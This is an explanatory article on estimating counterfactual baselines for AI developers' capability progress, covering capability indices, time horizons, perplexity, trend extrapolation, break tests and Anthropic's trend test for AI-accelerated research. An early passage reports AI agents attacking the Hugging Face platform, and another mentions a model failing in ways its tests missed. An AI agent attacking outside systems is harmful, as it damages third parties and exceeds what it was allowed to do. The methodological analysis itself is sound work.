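# Estimating what an AI developer's capability and safety spending would have been without a shock

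## What a counterfactual baseline is and what it measures

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of the path a quantity would have followed if a particular event had not occurred. Economists use such baselines to judge the effect of a tax or a minimum wage. In artificial intelligence (AI), they are used to estimate how much an outside event, such as an export ban on chips, a security incident or the loss of a data source, has changed an AI developer's progress or its spending on safety. The developer's actual path is on record, but an analyst has to construct the counterfactual one from the earlier trend, the supply of chips and money, the progress of other developers, or the company's own plans.

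For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, temporarily slowed its development of new models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: an incident in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. How far ahead would OpenAI be now if it had not slowed down?

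### The effect and the unobserved path

Let Y stand for the quantity of interest, for instance OpenAI's best score on some index of capability, and T0 for the date of the shock. A shock here means a dated event, originating outside the quantity itself, that may have changed its path. It need not originate outside the company, so a voluntary pause can qualify. Y(1) is the path with the shock and Y(0) the path without it. The effect at any date after T0 is the difference between the two at that date:

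effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

On a rising index, a negative effect means that the developer is behind where it would have been. After T0 only Y(1) is observable. The analyst replaces Y(0) with an estimate, Ŷ(0), which gives

estimated effect = Y(1) − Ŷ(0) = true effect + [Y(0) − Ŷ(0)]

The term in brackets is the baseline's error, and all of it carries over into the estimate. If the baseline is 3 points too high, a true loss of 2 points looks like a loss of 5. Scoring the developer's actual models more carefully does not reduce this error. Mistakes in those scores, and later revisions to them, are additional sources of error.

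This way of writing the problem comes from the statistics of cause and effect. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (Arkhangelsky and Imbens, 2024) surveys the methods for data that follow many units over many periods. According to the survey, most recent work in that field estimates the average effect on treated units during the periods when they were treated. The same restriction applies here, so an estimate of a slowdown's effect on OpenAI in 2026 does not measure the effect the same slowdown would have had on Google.

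An analyst also has to define Y(0) before estimating it. "Had it not slowed down" might mean a world in which the Hugging Face incident happened and OpenAI carried on regardless, or a world without the incident, in which the company's engineers would have spent no time on the aftermath. The shock is the slowdown in the first case and the incident in the second, so the two baselines can differ even with perfect data.

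### Past shocks, future shocks and continuing influences

The question of what a shock does to a developer can refer to any of three problems. The OpenAI question concerns a past shock, so spending with the shock, Y(1), is on record and only spending without it, Y(0), is missing.

For a question about next year's export ban, no path has been recorded yet, so both Y(1) and Y(0) are forecasts. An error common to both, such as overestimating the general pace of algorithmic progress, largely cancels in the subtraction, but an error in the guess at how the developer would respond to the ban does not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, recommends conditional forecasts of this kind, which estimate how capability trajectories would change under different investment, strategic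 or diplomatic scenarios. The report's reason is that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

Using the measured effect of a past shock to forecast the effect of a future one requires a separate argument. Arkhangelsky and Imbens point out that methods that let the effect vary without any structure across units and periods are poorly suited to the usual aim of predicting what the same intervention would do elsewhere or later.

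Some influences have been present all along. Suppose a developer has for years trained its models partly on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice called distillation. No recent stretch of data shows the developer without this help, so there is no undisturbed trend to extend. It is also easy to confuse how much of the developer's present level comes from distillation with how much it would lose if the rival cut off access tomorrow. If distillation has added 4 index points a year for three years, it accounts for 12 points of the present level. The developer would keep those 12 points after a cut-off, so it would lose nothing on the first day, but after a year it would be about 4 points below where continued access would have put it. Once the cut-off has a date, it can be treated as an ordinary shock, with Y(0) as the path on which access continues.

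### What every baseline needs

Whatever the method, an analyst has to choose an outcome measure, a date for T0, a period of earlier data to estimate from (the pre-shock window), and an assumption about what would have continued after T0. The assumption may be that a rate of growth would have held, or that the gap between the developer and its competitors would have stayed the same. The analyst cannot confirm it by observation, because it concerns a path that did not happen. Arkhangelsky and Imbens treat such assumptions as approximations that may be useful in a particular setting, rather than as simply true or false, and that seems right here too.

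The assumption is especially hard to defend for voluntary pauses. Arkhangelsky and Imbens observe that many current methods take limited account of the assignment mechanism, statisticians' term for the process that decides which units receive a treatment and when. OpenAI slowed down partly because Astra looked so capable, so the timing of the shock depended on capability, the quantity the analyst wants to measure. If Astra was a lucky jump above the trend, a baseline that extrapolates from it will be too high, and the estimated effect of the slowdown will be too large. If Astra marked the start of a faster trend, a baseline from the older data will be too low. The problem is milder for an export ban that a government imposes for its own reasons.

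A further difficulty is anticipation, meaning that behaviour changes before T0 because people expect the shock. This violates the standard assumption that Y(1) and Y(0) are identical up to T0, so the pre-shock window no longer shows the undisturbed developer. For example, a company that expects an export ban may buy chips early and bring its training forward. Suppose an index that normally rises 3.5 points in three months rises 5 points instead because of this rush. A baseline that starts from the level at T0 is then 1.5 points too high, and all of that excess later appears as a loss. If a company instead winds down its work ahead of an announced restriction, the baseline starts too low and the loss looks too small.

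The usual remedy is to end the pre-shock window at the first date on which the developer could have known what was coming, although the baseline must then be projected further. Earlier disturbances call for the same caution, even if nobody foresaw the shock. On 20 July 2026, some weeks before it announced the slowdown, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that its tests had not caught. A pre-shock window that runs up to the August announcement includes that episode.

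### How the capability measures are built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are poor material for a baseline because they fill up: once the best models score close to 100 per cent, further progress is invisible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They suppose that the score of a model on a benchmark follows

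score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a slope particular to the benchmark, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores about 73 per cent, and a model five units above it scores over 99 per cent, at which point the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. A harder benchmark still does. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all known scores together. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

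The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every C and D, or stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match, leaves the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fix the zero and unit by convention, using one older benchmark as the anchor. The public index rescales the numbers again. A gap of 2 points can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with another gap or with a rate of progress. On the original scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

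A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. If a shock moved a developer from one line of work to another, the index could stay level while the developer's abilities changed a good deal.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more tangible unit, the working time of a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in that unit, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The first version used 107 programming and software problems, according to the critic Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete one of them, a payment-processing system. METR runs a model on all the problems, fits a curve of success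 against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Marcus praises the construction of the problems but rejects human working time as a sound measure of difficulty for a machine. His objection affects what the horizon means in absolute terms, but it matters less for a baseline, which only compares a developer's models with one another, provided the measure stays the same throughout.

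The time horizon is already hard to measure for recent models. In its May 2026 notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Locating the curve's crossing point requires tasks on both sides of it, and the collection has few tasks that long. When a model solves most of the tasks, there is little or no data near the crossing point, so its estimated position depends on a handful of tasks and on the shape of the curve. If Y(1) and Y(0) are both above 16 hours, the time horizon cannot reliably distinguish them.

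The time horizon and the capability index are not independent, so agreement between them on the size of an effect is weaker confirmation than it looks. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (a perfect fit would be 1). Their conversion formula puts GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and GPT-5 at about 3 hours.

The third measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Lower is better. OpenAI published internal figures for this measure in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*,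 an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scores about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code held back from training, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token. GPT-4 scores about 0.91 (40 per cent), and a recent model about 0.76 (47 per cent).

### The same years on different measures

These measures diverge sharply between 2023 and the end of 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Benchmarks show much more progress over nearly the same interval. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is almost two years of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* cites a composite of leading benchmarks on which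 GPT-4 scores 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scores 69.

Both pictures can be right. In thezvi's reading, OpenAI's gains in those years came almost entirely from post-training, mainly from training models to reason step by step before they answer. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning drastically raises capability without changing perplexity.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the perplexity series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical developer that makes no progress for three months.

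| Measure | Normal progress per year | Progress lost in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scale (Ho and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Log-perplexity, 2022 to early 2026 (Cotra and Denain) | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| Log-perplexity, after February 2026 (Cotra and Denain) | 0.156 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.14 on the capability scale equals the distance between o3, OpenAI's strong reasoning model of early 2025, and GPT-5. A loss of 0.006 in log-perplexity would be very hard to detect. The choice of measure therefore partly determines the estimated effect, and it should depend on what the shock interrupted. A halt to pretraining may be detectable in perplexity long before it is detectable on any benchmark. A halt to the later reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and reward, cannot affect the base model's perplexity, because that stage starts after the base model is trained.

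It is unclear how far to trust the bend in the series. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on the economics of AI scaling, suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but concedes that it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits to a small amount of held-out data.

thezvi also raises a specific worry about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. If the newer tokenizer cuts the same code into, say, 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, and a model no better or worse than GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That alone would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. An error of this kind could make the flat years look flatter than they were. It would not explain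 the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

The weaknesses OpenAI lists for perplexity include the difficulty of comparing laboratories that use different data and the lack of any task people care about that perplexity corresponds to. The most awkward one for baselines is the unknown floor. Some text is unpredictable, so the loss cannot reach zero, but nobody knows the lowest loss possible. A straight line through the 2026 points will stop fitting at some level the analyst cannot identify in advance, and near the floor a small difference in perplexity may represent a large difference in capability. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-running investments in research and computing power, and less to AI systems helping with the work. If he is right, a pause in the summer of 2026 might not affect the series for months, because the work that determines the next few points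 was already finished.

### From an effect to a delay

Index points mean little to most readers, so analysts often restate an effect as a delay: how much later a level was reached than the baseline implies. For a baseline that rises steadily,

delay = [Y(0) − Y(1)] ÷ rate of the baseline

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a developer 2 points below its baseline is about 1.7 months behind (2 ÷ 14 = 0.14 years). A developer that halts completely for two weeks and then returns to its old pace ends up about half a point below its baseline.

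For a quantity that grows by doubling, such as the time horizon, the calculation uses ratios. If a model manages 8-hour tasks where the baseline implies 10-hour tasks, the shortfall is about a third of a doubling. The figures of Ho and colleagues imply a doubling time of roughly four to five months, so the delay is between 1.3 and 1.6 months.

Converting an effect into a delay means dividing it by the baseline's rate of change, so the delay is only as reliable as that rate. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer and obtained 0.819, a figure that thezvi reproduces. This is 0.059 above OpenAI's 0.76. The gap equals four and a half months at the pace since February 2026, but more than two and a half years at the pace of the preceding years. When a baseline is nearly flat, even a small effect can convert to an almost arbitrarily long delay, so it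 is safer to report the effect in its original units.

A delay can also change over time. A developer that loses two weeks and then resumes its former pace stays two weeks behind, but one whose pace drops from 14 points a year to 12 is 1.7 months behind after a year and 3.4 months after two. A reported delay should therefore include the date at which it is measured.

### Release dates and internal dates

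Most capability series place each model at its public release date, because outsiders know that date. But the model existed before then, while its developer finished training it, tested it and decided to sell it. The developer may also have used it internally, as OpenAI did with the long-running model whose access it paused in July 2026. OpenAI's perplexity chart mixes two kinds of date. Raschka labels its horizontal axis "release or evaluation date", and Cotra and Denain leave the one unreleased model out of their fit.

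A constant lag between a model's completion and its release would shift the whole series without changing its slope, but the lag has varied. Obsolete recounts that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, used technology that was nearly a year old. After GPT-4, competing companies released new models almost as soon as they had trained them. If a developer completes two models 24 months apart but holds the first back for nine months and the second for three, the releases are 18 months apart, and progress by release date looks a third faster than it was inside the company. A baseline that extends this rate will be too high and will show a loss after T0 even if no shock occurred.

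The estimated effect of a pause can depend on whether Y is the best model the public can use or the best model the company has. A company that stops releasing models but keeps training them falls behind on every public index, while its internal capability stays at the baseline. If a company stops training but still has a finished model to release, the pause has no public effect for months. Release lags can vary by well over the 1.7 months in the worked example, so an estimate of that size means little unless the analyst states which definition of Y it uses.

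## Extending the trend from before the shock

The simplest baseline uses only the developer's own past scores, with no data on rivals, chips or budgets. An analyst fits a line to the scores from before the shock, extends it past T0 and subtracts it from the developer's actual scores. This assumes that the old pace would have continued without the shock, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what that pace was.

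### From a fitted line to an estimated effect

The analyst first chooses the pre-shock window. A long window averages out lucky and unlucky models, but it can include years in which the developer worked at a different pace. The analyst then chooses the form of the trend. A straight line suits a quantity that rises by roughly equal amounts each year, as the ECI has done for years at a stretch. The time horizon grows by doubling, so the analyst fits the straight line to its logarithm.

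With t as time in years, a as the level at t = 0 and b as the gain per year, the fit to the pre-shock window is

Y = a + b × t

and the same line, extended past T0, is the baseline:

estimated effect = Y(1) − (a + b × t)

Least squares, the usual fitting rule, gives the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the line. Suppose a developer's last three models before a shock scored 140, 146 and 154 at half-year intervals. The least-squares line rises 14 points a year and reaches 160.7 half a year after the third model. If the next model is released on that date and scores 157, the estimated effect of the shock is −3.7 points, or a delay of about three months.

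A developer's best score rises in steps, with each release. A developer that gains 14 points a year by releasing a model every six months gains 7 points with each. The fitted line passes through the release points, so on the day before a release the developer's best score is 7 points below the line even without a delay. An analyst who measures a pause on an arbitrary date can therefore mistake the normal wait for the next model for a delay of up to six months. Comparing each release with the line on its release date avoids this error, but the analyst then has to wait for a release.

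### The interrupted time-series regression

When several scores exist on both sides of T0, an analyst can estimate the baseline and the effect together. The standard tool is the interrupted time-series regression:

Y = a + b × t + c × D + d × (t − T0) × D + error

D is 0 before the shock and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c is the immediate jump at T0 and d is the change in the yearly pace, so the effect at a later date t is c + d × (t − T0). For the two-week halt described earlier, c is about −0.5 and d is 0. For the lasting drop from 14 to 12 points a year, c is 0 and d is −2.

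With both terms in the equation, the scores after T0 don't affect a and b, so the baseline is the same line that the simpler procedure produces. If the analyst drops d to reduce the amount of data needed, the regression fits one slope to both periods. A real slowdown then lowers the baseline, and the estimate understates the loss. But keeping both terms requires enough post-shock models to separate a jump from a change of pace. A single model released after a pause shows only their combined effect.

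### When a unit's own past is enough

Economists face the same problem when a policy applies to everybody at once and leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, work out when forecasts from each unit's own past still give a correct average effect. They treat interrupted time series as a special case of their approach. Their estimator forecasts each of n units separately and averages the differences:

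average effect = (1/n) × sum over all units of [Y(1) − Ŷ(0)]

The forecasts have to be unbiased on average, meaning that overestimates and underestimates cancel out across units, but individual forecasts can be inaccurate.

Two theorems give conditions under which a forecast is unbiased. The first covers quantities without a fixed upward or downward trend. Such a quantity may fluctuate around a constant mean, follow a random walk (each period it moves by an unpredictable step that is zero on average), or be the sum of the two. Any weighted average of past values is an unbiased forecast, provided that the weights are fixed in advance and add to 1. The analyst does not have to know which of these processes generated the data.

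AI capability has a persistent upward trend, so the second theorem is the relevant one. It requires the forecasting formula to contain the true shape of the trend. For polynomial trends this means that the order of the fitted polynomial (0 for a constant, 1 for a straight line, 2 for a parabola) must be at least the true order. Too low an order gives a biased baseline, while too high an order leaves it unbiased but noisier. With the shortest possible window, the forecasts for the next period are:

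- order 0: the last score
- order 1: 2 × the last score − the one before it
- order 2: 3 × the last score − 3 × the one before it + the one before that

If every score contains an independent error of 1 point, those errors alone give the three forecasts standard errors of 1, 2.2 and 4.4 points. Longer windows reduce this noise but may include years with a different trend. Botosaru and colleagues recommend reporting results for several orders, such as 0 to 3, and ruling out order 0 when the data clearly trend. They warn against using the usual tests of forecast accuracy to choose the order, because those tests can favor an order that adds some bias if it reduces noise enough. They also suggest estimating the effect at a false, earlier policy date and checking that it is close to zero.

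Extending a trend from before the shock requires conditions that often fail in AI. The timing of the shock must be independent of the path the outcome would have taken without it. A pause prompted by a model's unexpected strength violates this condition. The method also requires that no unforecastable event affect all units together after the shock. If the whole industry discovers a better training method in the month after an export ban, a baseline extended from the banned developer's past attributes the discovery's effect to the ban. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group, or another outcome, that the discovery affected and the ban did not.

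A more basic limit is that the errors cancel out across many units, and an analyst of OpenAI has only one. The theorems do cover individual effects, so the estimate for a single developer can also be unbiased. But that means only that its errors would average out if history were repeated many times, so the one estimate the analyst has could still be far off.

### A worked example: o1 against earlier records

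In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that scored 142.7 on the ECI. To estimate how far this was above the earlier trend, we can treat the arrival of reasoning models as the shock. The trend uses the best score of any developer, so the baseline describes the whole industry's frontier, not just OpenAI's.

The window runs from GPT-4 (14 March 2023, 125.8) to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024, 130.0). The gain between them is 4.2 points over 464 days (1.27 years), or 3.3 points a year. Extending the line between the two models another 180 days, to o1 (17 December 2024), gives a baseline of 131.6 and a gap of 11.1 points. A least-squares line through all the record scores in the window is flatter, at about 2.7 points a year, and gives a baseline of about 130.1 and a gap of 12.6.

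Another defensible estimate uses the rate reported from Epoch AI's data for the period before 2024, about 8 points a year. Starting from GPT-4 and applying that rate for the 644 days to o1 gives 139.9, which reduces the gap to 2.8.

| Baseline | Points per year | Value on 17 December 2024 | Gap to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 | 130.1 | 12.6 |
| Line between these two models | 3.3 | 131.6 | 11.1 |
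| Earlier rate, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 133.9 | 8.8 |
| Earlier rate, starting from GPT-4 | 8 | 139.9 | 2.8 |

The first and last rows differ by 9.8 points, 6 of which come from the starting point. At 8 points a year from GPT-4, the frontier would have reached 136 by June 2024, but it stood at 130. A forecaster who starts the line from GPT-4 assumes that the industry would have made up this shortfall by December even without reasoning models, while one who uses a flat line assumes that the slow fifteen months had become the normal pace. The scores up to June 2024 cannot show which assumption is right.

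The right row depends on what the analyst wants to know. To estimate what reasoning added to the frontier as it stood in mid-2024, it makes sense to start from the last record, which gives a gap of roughly 9 to 13 points, before allowing for the wide interval around any line fitted to so few models. The last row is for judging whether o1 took the frontier beyond its longer-run pace, which it did only slightly. The rows differ even more when the gaps are converted to time. At 2.7 points a year, o1 arrived 4.7 years ahead of its baseline, compared with about four months at 8 points a year from GPT-4.

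### Searching for breaks

The conflict may arise because the trend changed pace in the middle of the window. Such a change would break the condition of the second theorem, because a single straight line would no longer have the true shape. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI looked for a change of this kind and placed it in April 2024. The best score rose about 90 per cent faster afterwards, at about 15 points a year instead of 8.

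To find a break, an analyst tries each plausible date, fits one line before it and one after it, and keeps the date at which the two lines together fit best. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so an improvement alone proves nothing. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. For n scores and straight lines, its statistic is

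F = [(S1 − S2) ÷ 2] ÷ [S2 ÷ (n − 4)]

where S1 is the sum of squared distances from a single line and S2 the sum from the two separate lines. Suppose that 12 models give S1 = 30 and S2 = 12. Then F = 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6, above the threshold of about 4.5 that chance alone would exceed in 5 per cent of cases.

That threshold holds only if the analyst picked the date in advance. With 12 models and at least three on each side of the date, there are seven possible dates. If the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 30 per cent. They overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. A search over many dates therefore needs a stricter threshold. If the analyst finds the date by searching and then treats it as known, the interval around the later pace is also too narrow because it omits the uncertainty about the date.

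The date of an outside shock such as an export ban is usually known, so the simple test is fair. A search is still a useful check. If the best break is three months before the ban, either the developer anticipated the ban or something else changed its pace.

Searching for a break date can also contaminate the baseline. Epoch AI located the April 2024 break using data up to December 2025, which include o1 and the reasoning models that followed. If an analyst studying o1 ends the baseline window in April 2024 because of that result, the baseline depends partly on the post-shock scores that will be compared with it. An analyst working in the summer of 2024 would have seen two months of data after the supposed break.

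### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic has used this method on itself. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for instance by doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic introduced a trend test for such an acceleration in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced that April but withheld from general release.

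The test uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its values are not comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. Anthropic includes only its models that advanced its own frontier and splits the series at a chosen model. It then fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means the pace did not change. With breakpoints at three successive models before Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3.

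The estimates vary this much because the later line has so little data. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before the Mythos Preview announcement. Over such a short period, the slope depends heavily on the exact dates. For example, a gain of 8 points is a pace of 48 points a year if it takes two months, but 32 if it takes three, so announcing the same model one month later would have cut the apparent pace by a third.

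The last score on the trend line, Mythos Preview's, is also uncertain because most benchmarks in the collection are too easy for the model, so few help determine its position. Anthropic calculated error bars by repeating the fit 100 times on random selections of 80 per cent of the benchmarks, and describes those for Mythos Preview as quite large. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could strengthen or weaken the result.

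Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and the Opus 4.7 card uses a measure that depends less on the breakpoint. Anthropic fitted one line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year, and measured how far later models were from it. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point. Dividing by the slope puts Mythos Preview 5.1 months ahead of the old trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead. A five-month lead is large, but it is a much less dramatic description of Mythos Preview than a pace 4.3 times as fast.

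The slope of 13.6 also differs from the slopes of 15.5 and 15.7 in the earlier card, although the two cards cover nearly the same period. The difference of about 2 points a year is as large as the lasting slowdown in the regression example above.

Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, while Opus 4.7 went on general sale. The trend therefore bent in April 2026 for Anthropic's best model, but not for the best model the public could use. Epoch AI's public index also gives little sign of a bend in the Opus line. Its *Claude Opus 4.7* lists that model at 157 and Anthropic's model of 5 February 2026, the release date of Opus 4.6, at 156. Because scores are rounded to whole points, the true gain could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points. At 13.6 points a year, the 70 days between the two models would normally bring 2.6.

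### Whether a deviation can show its own cause

A deviation from trend combines the effects of everything that changed after the window. Mythos Preview's 5.8-point deviation could come from better ideas by human researchers, AI tools that made them faster, a larger model or a favourable mix of benchmarks. Any combination that adds up to 5.8 fits the series equally well. Anthropic acknowledges that the bend alone does not show why it happened. The company needed evidence from outside the series to argue that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

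Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more of them. Outsiders weighing the interviews also have to consider that the company was judging whether it had crossed its own threshold.

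The second argument concerns timing. Whatever sped up the building of Mythos Preview happened before the model was finished, so any AI contribution came from its predecessors. This rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of its own jump, but the earlier models may still have contributed.

Third, on Anthropic's own figures, AI assistance is unlikely to explain most of the jump. In a staff survey, the geometric mean of the reported productivity gain from Mythos Preview was about fourfold, compared with working without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a 40-fold gain that doubles progress implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. That would add about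 4 points a year to a trend of 13.6 points a year, so accumulating 5.8 points would take some 17 months. Mythos Preview's predecessors were weaker and presumably helped less. The conclusion depends on the exponent, and Anthropic publishes neither its formula nor its data.

Anthropic followed up early staff claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic admits a selection bias, because it checked these claims but did not look for contributions that nobody had noticed.

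thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, favours another cause. He reads the position of Opus 4.7, almost exactly on the line, as support for the view that Mythos Preview stands above it because of its extra size. He adds that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models. The comparison is more informative than the deviation alone, since both models come from the same company in the same month. A general acceleration of Anthropic's research should have lifted both. Yet it does not separate size from a research advance that went into only one of them.

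The trend test can also miss a real effect of AI on progress. Anthropic reasons that if overall progress has not sped up, the company can be reasonably sure that AI has not sped it up either. This assumes that all other sources of progress held steady. Suppose that human research alone would have slowed from 14 points a year to 11 because the easy ideas had run out, while AI assistance added 3. Progress would stay on its old trend of 14 points a year, but after one year the developer would be 3 points above its counterfactual baseline, the level it would have reached without AI.

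### What the later models showed

Mythos Preview's early deviation from the trend could be a one-off step, after which progress resumed at the old pace from a higher level (a positive c in the interrupted time-series regression), or the start of a steeper trend (a positive d). Only results from later models can distinguish the two.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, left the slope ratios unchanged because it did not advance Anthropic's frontier. On a smaller set of 11 benchmarks, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. The drawback of counting only models that advance the frontier is that ordinary models released after an exceptional one can never bring the ratio down.

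Anthropic released a new model in June in two versions, which it describes as Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners. Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic estimates Opus 5 at 162.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 at 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), and considers the two statistically indistinguishable. Opus 5 is the first Opus model above the old trend line, as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on it. Anthropic does not interpret this as another change in slope after the one at Mythos Preview, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

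Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on the May set and Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July, a gain of 3.8 points. From early April to late July, a pace of 67.4 points a year would have added about 20 points, a pace of 28.8 about 8.5, and the old pace of 13.6 about 4. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark sets differ and Anthropic refits the whole index with each update, but it counts against the steepest estimate and tentatively fits a step followed by something like the old pace.

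The wide intervals also limit the method's use for smaller shocks. The interval for Opus 5 is 9.3 points wide, or about eight months of progress at the old rate. A two-week pause would shift the score of a developer's next model by half a point, which no trend line through scores this imprecise could detect from one release.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

So far the argument has been about the slope of a straight line and the date at which it bends. For the time horizon, the form of the curve itself is in dispute. METR's trend is exponential, with the horizon H doubling every d months:

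H = H0 × 2^(t/d)

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped logistic curve to METR's data instead and finds that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, has already passed. A logistic curve with ceiling L, steepness k and inflection at date m is

H = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

Far below the ceiling, the two curves are nearly identical. When the horizon is a tenth of L, an exponential with the same early growth is only 11 per cent higher. At the inflection point, where the horizon is half of L, the exponential is twice as high. Most of the data that could distinguish the curves therefore arrive late, and a good fit to the early years supports both.

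The S-curve can be tested, because if it describes the horizon in hours and is past its inflection point, its ceiling is less than twice the current level. METR's longest horizons at the turn of 2026 were around five hours, which would imply a plateau below about 11. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview, the limit of what its tasks can measure. Both estimates exceed the implied plateau, so the proposed slowdown did not come when predicted. These results do not exclude an S-curve in the logarithm of the horizon, which could have a far higher ceiling, and they do not show that the exponential will last.

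The choice of curve can change the baseline substantially even over a few months. Suppose a developer with a 5-hour horizon and a past doubling time of 4.5 months suffers a shock today. Three months later, the exponential baseline is 7.9 hours. If the horizon is instead at the inflection point of a logistic curve with the same early growth, the baseline is 6.1 hours. A new model with a 7-hour horizon would count as a loss of 0.9 hours against the exponential baseline but a gain of 0.9 hours against the logistic one.

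## Forecasts constrained by compute, money and access

Extending a trend works only if whatever drove it could have kept growing at the same rate. For AI developers this is often doubtful, because progress has relied on chips, money and, for some developers, access to a rival's models, all of which are hard to keep multiplying. A constrained forecast starts from these inputs. The analyst estimates how much computing power (compute) the developer would have had without the shock, and then what capability would have followed.

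Suppose a developer's score has risen 14 points a year while its compute grew a little over fourfold a year. A government then bans chip exports to it, and its score rises only 9 points over the next year. The trend alone implies that the ban reduced the gain by 5 points. But if the developer's investors had already refused to pay for more than a doubling of its chips, its score would have risen only about 9.8 points without the ban, by the calculation explained below. In that case, the ban reduced the gain by about 0.8 points.

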